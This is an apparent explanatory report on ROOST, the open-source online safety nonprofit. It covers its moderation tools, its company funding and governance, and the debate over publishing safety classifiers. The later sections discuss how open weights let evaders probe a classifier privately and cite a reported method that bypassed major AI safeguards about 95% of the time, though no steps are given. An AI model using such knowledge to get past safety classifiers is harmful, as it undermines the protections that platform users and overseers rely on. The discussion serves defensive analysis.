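# Praise and criticism of ROOST, the open-source online safety nonprofit

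## What ROOST is and why it was welcomed

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a nonprofit that builds and gives away software for trust and safety, the work of protecting a platform's users from harms such as abuse, fraud and illegal content. A website, game or chat service can use the tools to find harmful material, show it to a human moderator, act on the moderator's decision and report child sexual abuse. The software is open source, so anyone may read, run, change and share the code under a public licence. Each platform, not ROOST, decides what content to forbid.

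The organisation grew out of research at Columbia University in New York. In February 2024 Camille François, who taught there, helped start a Trust and Safety Tooling Consortium to survey existing open-source safety tools and identify what platforms still lacked. According to the Institute of Global Politics (2024), the Columbia body that housed the consortium, the money came from a fund whose contributors included Google, Discord and several philanthropies. The consortium then became an independent nonprofit with François as president, and launched on 10 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris.

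ROOST's launch press release, *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025), lists nine founding partners. Four are technology companies (Discord, Google, OpenAI and the game platform Roblox), four are philanthropic or public-interest organisations (the Knight Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, AI Collaborative and the Project Liberty Institute), and the ninth is Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive. ROOST said it had raised more than $27 million for its first four years but did not say how much each donor gave. François, in *Launching ROOST*, put the initial funding at $28 million, and Columbia University's school of international affairs put it at more than $28 million (Columbia SIPA, 2025).

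Discord's chief legal officer, Clint Smith, chairs the board. François called the technology companies fundamental partners but stressed that ROOST is not a membership body for corporations. A larger group of "launch partners", including Mozilla, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Wikimedia and the social network Bluesky, lent their names and expertise.

### From an upload to a report

Suppose a user of a small chat service uploads an image that may be child sexual abuse material (CSAM). If the service runs Coop, ROOST's review console, its server sends Coop the image and any information the service has about the uploader and the context. ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0* describes what can happen next.

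One check is hash matching, in which software reduces the image to a digital fingerprint and compares it with those of images that investigators have already identified. Coop can do this through a free program from Meta if the service has credentials for a fingerprint database, such as the one at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child abuse material in the United States. New images, whether photographed or AI-generated, have no fingerprint on file, so Coop can check them with a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories, here by estimating how likely the image is to show abuse. Google offers one, and ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes another that OpenAI added on 16 November 2026.

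The chat service chooses in advance what each score triggers. Coop may act automatically or queue the image for a person to review, with the most likely cases in a higher-priority queue. The reviewer sees the image alongside the uploader's history, the classifier's score and any related complaints. Because this work can harm reviewers, Coop can show images blurred or in greyscale, and it mutes videos by default. Coop passes the reviewer's decision to the service's own systems, which delete the image or take another step the service has chosen. Coop also files the report with NCMEC and keeps a record of the decision.

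ROOST wrote little of this code from scratch. The startup Cove had sold it as a hosted moderation service to companies including the software firm Notion. ROOST bought the technology in July 2025 and spent months removing the parts that tied it to Cove's commercial set-up, so that other organisations could run it on their own machines. ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) dates the first release to February 2026 and version 1.0 to June.

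Discord donated Osprey, the rules engine. In the chat service example, Osprey would look at the uploader's behaviour, while Coop looks at the image. Everything a user does on a platform, such as logging in, sending a message or creating an account, can be sent to Osprey as an event with data attached. Osprey tests each event against rules written by the platform's staff. Miller and Ayu, in *Osprey*, give a toy example from Discord's engineering team in which an event contains a known spammer's email address. A rule matches the address, labels the account "spammer" and returns the verdict "reject". Osprey also stores the results, so an investigator can search them for, say, a spike in new accounts, then write a rule against the pattern and have it running within minutes.

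In Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety*, Smith wrote that the release is not a stripped-down version and that Discord itself now runs it. That seems fair for the engine, but Miller and Ayu explain that Discord did not release its full set of rules, which numbered 2,288 in December 2025, or the internal services that some of the engine's functions depend on. A newcomer therefore gets a working engine but has to write most of what goes into it. When ROOST's *Coop 1.0* came out in June 2026, Coop and Osprey still ran independently, and showing Coop's reviewers what Osprey had flagged was still only planned.

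### A classifier that reads the rules

The third main item is gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that OpenAI released on 29 October 2025. It is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. It comes in two sizes, of roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), ROOST identified what developers needed, tested the model and helped produce the documentation. ROOST also opened a forum, the ROOST Model Community, where safety staff and researchers share their experience of using such models.

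An ordinary classifier learns a policy only from thousands of examples labeled as allowed or forbidden, so its developers have to retrain it if the policy changes. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the user supplies the written policy along with the content to judge. The model reasons about how the policy applies to the content, then returns a decision and its reasoning. ROOST calls this design "bring your own policy". A gaming forum could write a rule against posts that discuss cheating, test it, find it too strict and reword it the same afternoon without any training data. OpenAI describes the model as a classifier of messages and chats, so the chat service above would use it to judge the conversation around the image and would need other tools for the image itself.

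OpenAI acknowledges that this flexibility has drawbacks. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and the model's reasoning takes enough time and computing power that it is difficult to run on everything a platform carries. With its internal version, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look. A small platform that wants to copy this arrangement needs those other classifiers too.

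### The argument for sharing the tools

Most of the case for ROOST is about giving platforms without large budgets access to working safety tools. It assumes that platforms all need much the same things. In Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025), the technology journalist Casey Newton quotes Juliet Shen, ROOST's head of product, as saying that most of the engineers and product managers interviewed for the project were frustrated at rebuilding the same tools at every company. Smith told Newton that Snap and Reddit had already made what Discord needed, but only for themselves. Both hold posts at ROOST, but the premise is easy to believe for a review queue or a link to NCMEC, which need not differ much between a chat app and a photo site. It is weaker for rules and policies, which ROOST leaves to each platform.

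The case for ROOST also depends on the premise that most platforms can neither build nor buy these tools. The safety team at Bluesky, a ROOST launch partner, said that matching an established social network's protections takes hundreds of tools and millions of dollars. ROOST reports that many platforms review content by hand and in spreadsheets because commercial consoles cost too much or cannot be adapted.

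Some free tools existed before ROOST. Newton mentions Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which helps platforms identify CSAM, and the Meta program that Coop now uses. ROOST says detection was only part of the problem, because documentation for hash matching was scarce and platforms with a working detection tool still needed somewhere to review the results and a way to report them. OpenAI, for example, offers its new CSAM classifier free only to organisations that apply, are approved and can show that they have both. On this account, Coop matters mainly because it gives small platforms the review and reporting tools they need to get access to a detector.

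"Free" here means free of licence fees. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) reports that Kyodo, a small messaging platform, pays $260 a month for servers to support six reviewers, 60% less than the alternatives. Kyodo's staff had previously filed every NCMEC report by hand. They struggled to install Coop because its documentation was incomplete at the time, but succeeded with help from ROOST's volunteers. The case shows that access at that price is possible, but it is weak evidence of how a typical small team would fare, because ROOST chose and published this success story itself.

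The last premise is that a private supplier can vanish. Newton's example is Smyte, a San Francisco startup that scanned its clients' content for spam, abuse and fraud. Twitter bought it on 21 June 2018 and, Newton writes, cut off the clients 30 minutes after announcing the purchase. About-Fraud's *Smyte Leaves Customers in the Lurch* names Zendesk, Indiegogo, Meetup and Musical.ly among the companies affected. Twitter had spoken of a transition plan, according to PortSwigger's *Anti-abuse services said to have been terminated with no warning*, but several customers complained that the service had disappeared before they could move. Discord, also a customer, had to build its own safety systems from scratch. François says this experience convinced Discord that an open system would be better.

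If all three premises hold, it makes sense to pay for the common tools once and release them under a licence that nobody can revoke. A platform that runs Osprey on its own servers would keep it even if ROOST closed or Discord changed its mind. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* likewise describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a permanent resource that can never be withdrawn. Unlike the sale of Smyte, the sale of Cove, another safety startup, ended with its code being made public.

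The protection does not cover every service a Coop user may rely on, though. Google's classifier and OpenAI's moderation service run on those companies' computers, and the fingerprint databases require credentials from their owners. Any of these suppliers could still cut off a Coop user, roughly as Twitter cut off Smyte's clients. The user would have to find another detector but would keep the queues, the records and the reporting link, which is much more than Smyte's clients kept.

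### Who praised it, and for what

The best-known endorsements all date from launch day, eight months before Osprey's first release, so they were based on the plan and the people behind it.

Newton wrote as an outsider who had spent two years reporting on cuts to platforms' safety teams, and Platformer is not among ROOST's listed partners. Newton called the idea overdue, compared it to the open-source tools that changed cybersecurity, and thought the platforms' commitments gave it a good chance of success. Newton also pointed out that Meta, Reddit and Snap had not joined. However, the article's two main interviewees were Shen and Smith, and Newton introduced Smith only as Discord's legal chief, not as the chair of ROOST's board.

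Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the longest-standing tie to ROOST. It gave what Mozilla's *ROOST* describes as a small seed grant to the Columbia research that became ROOST, and was later a launch partner. It praised ROOST as a nonprofit that could act as a counterweight to the big commercial AI labs, much as the Linux and Apache foundations supplied shared software for an earlier internet. Mozilla was also arguing its side of an older dispute over open-source AI. It recalls that governments and large labs at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit had concentrated on existential risks from AI and proposed limits on open-source models, and it welcomed ROOST as a sign that opinion had turned. That part of the praise would depend on the politics of open AI rather than on how ROOST's tools turned out.

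Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets, is also a partner. Writing for the company in *ROOST*, Jernite complained that developers guard safety techniques as a competitive advantage, which leaves small developers without tools and outsiders unable to see the choices that large firms make. In Jernite's view, even a rich company's safety work improves when the people it affects can inspect and criticise it, so open tools would be worth having even if every platform could afford closed ones. Jernite has since written with François and ROOST's technology chief, Vinay Rao, about documenting child-safety classifiers.

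The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington, also joined as a partner. In *CDT Celebrates the Launch of the Open Source Tooling Initiative ROOST*, Givens, Ruane and Bhatia welcomed the prospect of safety tools for services of any size, especially small, nonprofit and decentralised platforms. They expected openness to make companies' practices easier to examine. Unlike the other three, they also warned that open-source tools make moderation easier but not more accurate, and that automated systems will keep misreading sarcasm, nuance and context. If ROOST succeeds, more platforms will use such systems, and they thought this made it more urgent to involve civil society in decisions about how the systems operate.

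## Whether company funding compromises ROOST

People voiced suspicion of the companies behind ROOST within a day of its launch. The suspicion combines three worries: that the companies are buying a better reputation, that they steer what ROOST builds, and that ROOST could not survive without them. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a company might get undeserved credit for a tool that works well and that it does not control.

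### The case against the funders

The fullest criticism is *Roost Must Prove Itself Good. That's a Reasonable Request*, an essay that a blogger writing as Aramzs published on 11 February 2025. Aramzs begins by accusing Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord of avoiding moderation when it cost them money. Aramzs writes that Google had recently dismissed about half the staff of Jigsaw, its unit for moderation and safety tools, and that Roblox faced a class action alleging that it exploited children. Aramzs adds that Discord hired trust and safety staff only after organisers of the deadly Unite the Right rally had used its service, and that OpenAI had shown little willingness to moderate its own platform or to work in open source.

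Aramzs also thought the launch looked like "reputation washing" for the companies, and that ROOST might later shield its funders from liability or give them an excuse for failures they could afford to fix themselves. Running free software still requires paying for servers, and Aramzs expected that money to end up with one of the funders. Aramzs concluded that ROOST starts out short of trust and has to earn it by producing good software.

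Aramzs concedes that ROOST's leaders are good people with solid backgrounds, and that three of its partners (Wikimedia, CDT and the Rescue Lab at the University of Massachusetts) have rarely, if ever, given cause for criticism. Aramzs also accepts that ROOST may produce effective tools and promises to celebrate if it does.

The charges are brief and vary in strength. Before the launch, Aramzs had never heard of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group linked to Eric Schmidt, but still called it an apparent front for lobbying against AI regulation. The charge that OpenAI did not work in the open is now outdated, since OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard eight months later. The complaint about Roblox is much better supported, and other journalists had already made it.

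The essay also quotes Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of large AI companies, who reacted to the launch with "Satire is dead. Truly." The essay is the only known source for the remark and does not give her reasoning, so the quotation shows little more than that she found the partnership absurd.

Some of ROOST's defenders answered that the critics did not understand moderation. Aramzs quotes a technical adviser to Bluesky, a ROOST partner, who said that nobody could moderate an online space of more than about ten people without heavy use of AI. That is an exaggeration, since many platforms still review content by hand, but it is probably right for a network of Bluesky's size. The claim answers people who object to AI in moderation, but it does not answer the complaint about the funders' records and motives, because Aramzs already accepted that moderators need machine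 learning.

Aramzs's one worry about the technology was that OpenAI would bring in expensive general-purpose models for jobs that cheaper, specialised ones do better. This has turned out about half right. gpt-oss-safeguard is a large reasoning model, and OpenAI admits that a well-trained classifier can beat it. But hash matching and Osprey's hand-written rules don't need such a model, and ROOST promises in its roadmap to keep offering versions of its tools without AI features.

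### What the companies gain

Roblox treated membership as good publicity. Its *Becoming a founding partner of open source initiative key to online safety* (2025) presents joining ROOST as a way to "expand our leadership position in online safety". OpenAI also gained some goodwill. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, told Fortune that the release of gpt-oss-safeguard seemed to have been well received, partly because it looked like a gift to the community.

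OpenAI may have had a commercial motive too. Nolan (2025) explains in *OpenAI's new safety tools* that business customers had been moving towards OpenAI's rival Anthropic, partly because of its reputation for stronger safety controls. Nolan cites a July 2025 estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 32% of business use of language models and OpenAI 25%. Nolan does not name the people who suspect this motive, and the motive would not make the model any less useful. Mavroudis thought the model would probably help small firms that could not train their own classifier.

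The press was less credulous than Aramzs feared. Platformer was enthusiastic, but Engadget's *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group* noted that Bloomberg Businessweek had reported on Roblox's "pedophile problem" in 2024, and said that ROOST would not make all such problems go away.

Aramzs, writing the day after the launch, had no example of support for ROOST shielding a company from liability. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. So supporting ROOST does not keep a company out of court, although a company could still cite its support to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

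Whether a funder uses ROOST as an excuse to neglect its own users is harder to test. The evidence would be in that company's staffing and its handling of complaints. Even excellent tools from ROOST for everyone else would not settle the question.

### Whether free tools can replace legal duties

Amanda Brock welcomed ROOST because she thinks AI should be governed through open-source tools instead of regulation. Brock runs OpenUK, which promotes open technology in Britain and is not listed among the partners in ROOST's *Who we work with*. In Tech.eu's *New ROOST initiative launches at Paris AI Summit*, she called this approach the "only plausible route" to safety that still allows innovation, and contrasted it with the European Union's "cumbersome and complex AI Act". Her argument might worry ROOST's critics more than the publicity does, because if companies could persuade governments of it,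 funding ROOST would be a cheap way to avoid regulation.

The comparison is odd because the AI Act and ROOST do different jobs. The Act places obligations on the makers and users of AI systems in many fields, while ROOST supplies software for moderating content. The EU regulates moderation mainly through another law, the Digital Services Act. Even there, a free tool only makes it cheaper to act, and a platform that does not want to look for abuse can choose not to install it.

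Coop's reporting feature shows why legal duties and ROOST's software work better together. US law requires online services to report CSAM to NCMEC, but ROOST notes that more than 8% of the reports the industry sent in 2024 contained too little information for NCMEC to tell where the offence had happened or which police force should receive the case. ROOST is designing Coop's report form around the details that investigators need. This helps platforms file more useful reports, and the legal duty gives them a reason to install Coop. Bluesky made a similar point at the launch, when it praised ROOST for helping small platforms meet regulatory requirements.

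Many child-safety campaigners want more legislation. The children's rights charity 5Rights organised the *Joint statement on the 'Child safety online' report* (2026), in which more than 140 organisations and experts asked the president of the European Commission to turn an expert panel's recommendations into binding law. Their concern was regulation in general rather than ROOST.

A company can also pay for voluntary tools while its trade association fights binding rules. According to Issue One's *Press releases*, Patriot Voices, a US nonprofit that opposed the Kids Online Safety Act, raised about $740,000 in 2024. Of this, $580,000 came from NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google's parent, Alphabet. This does not connect ROOST to any lobbying, and an association's spending may not reflect what each member wants. But it is a reason not to take a company's support for ROOST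 as a sign that it would accept legal duties.

### Who decides what ROOST builds

When ROOST announced its first board in December 2025, François said in *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance* that the directors would anchor its independence. By June 2026, ROOST's *Meet Our Team* listed ten directors. Two worked for founding companies: Clint Smith of Discord and Vincent Courson, who leads child-safety work at Google. Smith signed an article as board chair earlier that year, but by June he shared the post with Eli Sugarman of the Hewlett Foundation, which is not a founding partner. OpenAI and Roblox had no director on the board.

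The companies therefore cannot outvote everyone else. But several of the other directors have ties of their own. Mark Surman is president of Mozilla, which gave a grant for the original research. François thanked Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, as part of the team at the Project Liberty Institute, another founding partner. Jamil Jaffer works for a venture capital firm that invests in trust and safety. Angela Lungati, who runs the open-source nonprofit Ushahidi, seems more independent.

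Later in 2026 ROOST added three directors, including Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who heads the news site Rappler. Ressa works for none of the founding companies. But she is a colleague of François at Columbia, supported the project before its launch and joined the panel that presented gpt-oss-safeguard. She is therefore a stronger check on the companies than on ROOST's management.

The headcount matters less than what happens when a funder's interests are at stake. François's announcement does not explain how the board chooses its members, or whether Smith and Courson must step aside from decisions that affect their employers.

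A separate Technical Design Committee is largely responsible for technical decisions. Under ROOST's *Project Roles*, the board appoints this committee, which guides the overall roadmap and can break ties when a project's maintainers disagree. The maintainers decide which code to accept day to day. In *Open by Design*, Bertucio said ROOST recruited the first committee's members for their expertise and engagement with the community.

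That is hard to reconcile with one appointment. In February 2025, before there was much of a community to engage with, François wrote that Roblox would co-chair ROOST's technical advisory committee. In December, Shen's *Introducing ROOST's Roadmap & Inaugural Technical Design Committee* named Naren Koneru, who leads safety engineering at Roblox, as one of the two co-chairs. Koneru has a decade of experience in open-source software and may well deserve the job, but it looks as though Roblox had a co-chair position before anyone considered candidates.

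The committee has eight members, including both co-chairs. Koneru and Sam Toizer, who leads safety products at OpenAI, worked for founding companies when Shen announced the committee. A third member, Hailey Elizabeth, worked at Bluesky at the time and had moved to Discord by June 2026. ROOST's rules treat contributors as individuals, not as delegates of their employers, so the move did not formally give Discord a seat, although it did give Discord's engineers a colleague on the committee. Members serve for 18 months and will help design the process for choosing their successors.

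Companies may also influence ROOST less directly, through its leaders' backgrounds. The November 2026 version of ROOST's *Meet Our Team* and Shen's announcement show that its president, chief operating officer, head of product and technology chief have all worked at Google. This is not surprising, since few people have run safety systems at scale outside large companies, and a former job is not a conflict of interest. But such a team may naturally see safety as a problem for platform staff to solve with better software.

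The most suggestive sign that company funding may have affected what ROOST builds is its lack of a classifier for new CSAM. Shen reported that users had repeatedly pleaded for one with an open licence. ROOST has not built it, and Coop users instead rely on classifiers that Google and OpenAI control, which suits both companies. But ROOST's decision also has an innocent explanation, because it has ruled out building detection models of any kind, and training one on illegal images is difficult for almost anyone. ROOST says it would welcome a partner who wanted to try building one.

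Some of ROOST's other choices suggest that its funders don't control it. Its collection of safety models now includes models from the French company Mistral, a competitor of OpenAI, and the Canadian research institute Mila. On 10 November 2026 ROOST also announced a study of how accurate CSAM detection tools are, led by Rebecca Portnoff, a member of the technical committee. If the study covers Google's and OpenAI's classifiers and ROOST publishes unflattering results about them, that would be better evidence of independence than who sits on its board.

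### One company's idea of safety

A company could also shape moderation on other platforms without a seat at ROOST. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, raised this concern about OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard in remarks to VentureBeat that Nolan quotes. Thickstun argued that any safety standard reflects the values of the organisation that made it and the limits of that organisation's models. If the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards, he warned, "we risk institutionalizing one particular perspective on safety". He was criticising OpenAI's model, not ROOST, but ROOST had helped to test and promote it.

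ROOST answered this concern on the day of the release, saying that users write their own policy and so do not have to adopt OpenAI's rules. This is a good answer as far as the written rules go, because OpenAI's usage policy does not become the policy of a gaming forum that downloads the model.

It is less convincing about how the model interprets those rules. Suppose a forum bans posts that encourage self-harm, and a member describes their own past self-harm to a recovery group. Whether the model flags the post depends on how it interprets "encourage", which it learned from training examples that OpenAI chose and has not released. OpenAI's choices might also affect how much weight the model gives to context, whether it tends to flag or allow borderline posts, and how well it handles slang or less common languages. The model might also fail to follow a rule that conflicts with the rest of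 its safety training.

These are only possibilities. A platform could look for them by giving several models the same policy and posts, then studying where they disagree. It could then reword the policy or retrain the model on its own examples. But "bring your own policy" was supposed to make collecting examples unnecessary, and a small team is likely to skip that work.

Small teams may not write their own policies either. Shen listed wider access to sample policies for particular harms, such as terrorist content, among ROOST's priorities for 2026. This would help platforms with no policy staff. It would also give many platforms similar rules, so who writes the samples could matter as much as the model's training.

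Thickstun's warning depends on the whole industry adopting one company's standards, which looks less likely than it did in 2025. Besides Mistral and Mila, Roblox and the startups Zentropi and Musubi have contributed safety models to ROOST's collection, so a platform that dislikes how OpenAI's model applies its rules can try a different one.

### If a funder left

ROOST has not said how much each donor gave, so outsiders cannot work out how much funding it would lose if Google or OpenAI withdrew. It announced $27 million for its first four years, a little under $7 million a year. ROOST credits philanthropic donors with paying for Cove's technology, so companies are not the only funders that have mattered.

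Under the open licences, none of Discord, OpenAI or ROOST can take back what has already been released. ROOST controls the official repositories, but anyone may "fork" a project by copying the code and developing the copy separately. ROOST describes this as a real check on its control. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, an outside body that vets open technology, reviewed Coop's licensing and ownership before adding Coop to its registry in November 2026.

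However, an open-source licence doesn't require anyone to keep maintaining the software. Abusers change their methods, so safety software soon becomes less useful if nobody updates it. Maintaining a fork takes engineers, and the small platforms that ROOST exists to serve have the fewest to spare. More than 50 people have contributed to Coop, but their contributions include bug reports and reviews as well as code.

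Discord, at least, has a business reason to keep supporting ROOST. It runs the released version of Osprey on its own platform, and it says it adopts useful changes from other contributors and shares its own. That is probably a firmer basis for long-term support than generosity. It also gives Discord an interest in which improvements come first, and ROOST chose Osprey's planned features for 2026 after watching analysts at Discord and Bluesky work. The features include a way to write rules without code and a mode for testing rules before they take effect, both of which a much smaller platform would also want.

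## Whether publishing safety tools helps people evade them

Discord benefits when outside engineers improve Osprey, but spammers can download the code too. ROOST's community manager said in *Stop reinventing in isolation*, a 2026 talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, that openness had historically been taboo in trust and safety because people assumed that discussing their protections would teach bad actors to evade them. Whether that assumption is right depends a good deal on what a safety team publishes.

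### What is public and what is restricted

A platform can publish one part of its safety system without publishing the others. The parts include the software code, the weights (trained parameters) of any classifier the platform uses, and the platform's own rules and thresholds, such as how many new accounts from one internet address count as suspicious. Child-safety work also depends on hash lists of known illegal images, and on the images themselves, which developers need to train a classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

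| Tool | Public | Private or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Osprey | The code | Each platform's rules, including Discord's |
| Coop | The code | Each platform's thresholds; the hash lists Coop can check |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | The weights | OpenAI's training examples; each user's policy, unless the user publishes it |
| OpenAI's CSAM classifier | A description of the model and its test results | The weights, the training images and access to the model |

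The last of these, OpenAI's CSAM classifier, is free but not open. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI offers it to vetted organisations through its API, so the model stays on OpenAI's computers and platforms send their images there. ROOST says that other free tools for finding new CSAM also require applicants to be able to review and report what they find. It attributes this requirement to the sensitivity of the material rather than to a fear of evasion. Even so, vetting makes it harder for an abuser to experiment with the classifier.

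OpenAI (2026) did publish a model card, a document that describes how a developer built and tested a model and where it performs badly. Coop now has a space for a model card beside every outside classifier it connects to, and leaves the fields empty if the supplier has not provided one.

The training images can't legally be published in most countries, because possessing them is a crime. The owners of hash lists decide who may use the lists. ROOST has complained that this process is opaque, but its complaint is about how hard it is to get access and does not amount to a call to publish the lists.

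A platform has to tell its users what it forbids, but it can keep its detection methods secret. A forum's public ban on spam reveals very little about the Osprey rule that enforces it. The distinction is less clear with gpt-oss-safeguard, because the model applies the written policy directly. A forum that pastes its public guidelines into the model has, in effect, published its detection rules. The same would be true of a platform that adopted one of ROOST's planned sample policies word for word.

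### The case for secrecy

The argument against publishing safety tools holds only if three conditions are met. Evaders must learn something useful from the published material that they could not learn by using the platform. They must be able to exploit it faster than defenders can respond. The harm they do must also outweigh the benefit to platforms that would otherwise have no such tool.

Osprey's code reveals little that would help people evade it. At FOSDEM, ROOST staff explained that a platform worried about fraud might look at how soon a new account makes its first post. The code shows that Osprey can run a rule like this, but not whether a particular platform has one or whether it treats ten seconds or ten minutes as suspicious, which a fraudster would want to know. If fraudsters work it out by trial and error, the platform's staff can change the rule within minutes. A bug in the engine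 itself would be more serious because it could affect every platform that runs Osprey, but the maintainers could fix it like any other bug.

The argument is much stronger against publishing weights. Someone who has a classifier's weights can test it in private, as often as they like, until they find content it misjudges. The platform sees none of this, so it cannot ban the person for trying. Keeping the written policy secret helps only a little, because the weakness may lie in the model and appear under many policies.

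Defenders also respond more slowly. A platform can reword its policy at once, but if that does not help, somebody has to train a better version of the model and every platform has to install it. ROOST praised the permanence of gpt-oss-safeguard, but that permanence also means OpenAI cannot recall a version that turns out to have a serious weakness.

Whether the harm outweighs the benefit depends on what a platform had before. Suppose a published classifier catches 80 of every 100 abusive posts until people learn to evade it, and then catches only 50. A platform that had no classifier now catches 50 posts it used to miss. A platform that gave up a private classifier that caught 80 now catches 30 fewer. The first platform could also end up worse off if it trusted the classifier enough to stop reviewing content by hand.

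### Three experts on gpt-oss-safeguard

In November 2025, a week after OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, Nolan reported three researchers' views of the model for Fortune. They judged it mainly as a way to screen what chatbots accept and produce, and the article does not mention ROOST.

David Krueger, an AI safety professor at Mila, which later became a ROOST partner, said that publishing such models "can help attackers as well as defenders". He expected the release to make this safeguard and similar ones easier to bypass. Nolan notes that techniques developed against open models sometimes work against closed ones, so the release could weaken the defences even of companies that never published anything or used gpt-oss-safeguard. In the example above, a platform that kept its private classifier might still catch fewer than 80 posts.

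Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, accepted that the release would teach evaders something but thought determined ones would succeed anyway. He said he and his colleagues had recently found, without looking for one, a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. In his view, an open classifier is still useful because it stops people who make less effort.

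This is a good argument as long as the methods stay with the people who invent them. If one of them posts a working method online, the people Trager expects the classifier to stop can copy it, even though they would never have found it themselves. His 95% figure also comes from AI developers' safeguards and may not apply to a game or forum, which has other ways to catch an abuser. A message that fools the classifier may still come from an account that Osprey flags for its behaviour, or a user may report it.

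Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected "short-term pain" followed by defences that are hard to circumvent, because sharing how a defence works lets others strengthen it. He also thought OpenAI probably saw little risk to its own products, since it has other safeguards and teams that constantly test them. A small forum that downloads gpt-oss-safeguard has no such team, so it would suffer the short-term pain and have to rely on others for the improvements.

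Krueger was describing what attackers gain from the release, while Mavroudis was mostly describing what defenders gain later, so their views do not really conflict. It is still unclear whether the improvements will arrive and whether they will reach the platforms that need them.

ROOST promoted the release as a chance for anyone to study a moderation model already at work in important products, which makes Krueger's concern a little more pressing. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* compares the two published versions with the company's internal model on two sets of test examples. It uses the F1 score, which accounts for both missed violations and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect classifier. On one set, both published versions scored 82.9% and the internal model scored 82.8%. On the other, the published versions scored 79.3% and 79.9%, and the internal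 model scored 81.3%. Models with similar scores can still have different weaknesses, but an evader who studies a published version is studying a model about as good as the one OpenAI uses.

### How far the cybersecurity comparison holds

ROOST's community manager responded briefly to the old taboo against publishing safety tools, telling the FOSDEM audience that "security through obscurity", or relying on attackers not knowing how a system works, is not really valid. The audience was full of open-source developers, who were probably easy to persuade.

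Newton had made the argument more fully in Platformer when ROOST launched. In the 1980s and early 1990s, most companies built their own security software. Then free tools appeared, such as Snort, which detects intruders on a network, and OpenSSL, which encrypts data in transit. Newton wrote that opening the code mostly made everyone safer, although using these tools had seemed unwise at first because hackers could read the code too. His reasons were that many people looked at the code, so they found and fixed flaws sooner, and that more companies could afford the tools.

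ROOST's answer draws on an older principle from cryptography. Cryptographers design a cipher to stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key, which they keep secret. Osprey fits this principle well, with its code as the cipher and each platform's rules as the key. A classifier is harder to divide this way because its weights are both the mechanism and what an evader would most like to examine.

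The comparison also depends on how people fix mistakes. OpenSSL contained a flaw called Heartbleed, which could expose passwords and other private data on many websites. The flaw was in public code for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014, so publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will notice a problem. But once researchers found the flaw, a small code change removed it, and anyone could check that it was gone.

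A classifier's mistakes can rarely be fixed that way, because no single line of code makes it miss an image. Its developers usually have to retrain it on more or better examples, which can change its decisions about other content, and then measure whether it does better overall. For example, Newsroom America reported that OpenAI estimated its new CSAM classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. That would spare reviewers a lot of distressing and pointless work, but leave roughly as much abuse undetected as before.

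The same classifier shows how hard it can be to fix a publicly known weakness. Its main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the results. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) drew attention to this gap and asked OpenAI to investigate it. Two of the five authors, François and Shen, work for ROOST, which had just connected the classifier to Coop. Hardly anyone can close the gap, because outsiders have neither the weights nor, in most cases, any legal way to hold the images, and OpenAI itself depends on data from other organisations.

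Rodriguez and colleagues still think OpenAI was right to publish the figures, because hiding a risk does not remove it and nobody can tell whether other suppliers' classifiers are any better. They point out that transparency has helped reduce racial bias in other kinds of image recognition. It is slower than patching because it relies on outside pressure and better data, but it can still improve a model. The figures are also probably more useful to defenders than to abusers. A detection rate helps a safety team decide which images a person should check, but an abuser can't use it to tell whether the classifier will catch a particular image.

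A platform can also work around a weakness without waiting for a new model. François and Rao made this point with three co-authors in Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety*. A team that knows its classifier does badly on certain images can send those images to human reviewers or add another safeguard. In Coop, the team might lower the score at which an image goes to a reviewer, which would catch more abuse but give reviewers more to look at. This is the closest most platforms could come to patching the model, and it depends on someone having published the weakness.

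Outsiders can go further with gpt-oss-safeguard because they have its weights. Nolan mentions that researchers might be able to adjust the weights to make the model harder to fool without reducing its accuracy. But the improved copy would help only the platforms that installed it, and someone would have to keep producing new ones. When OpenAI improves a classifier it runs on its own computers, every customer can get the new version at once.

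So Newton's comparison works well for Osprey and Coop. It is not yet established for published weights, but it is reasonable to hope it will hold if people who find weaknesses report them and someone with enough data and computing power retrains the model.

### What evidence would decide the matter

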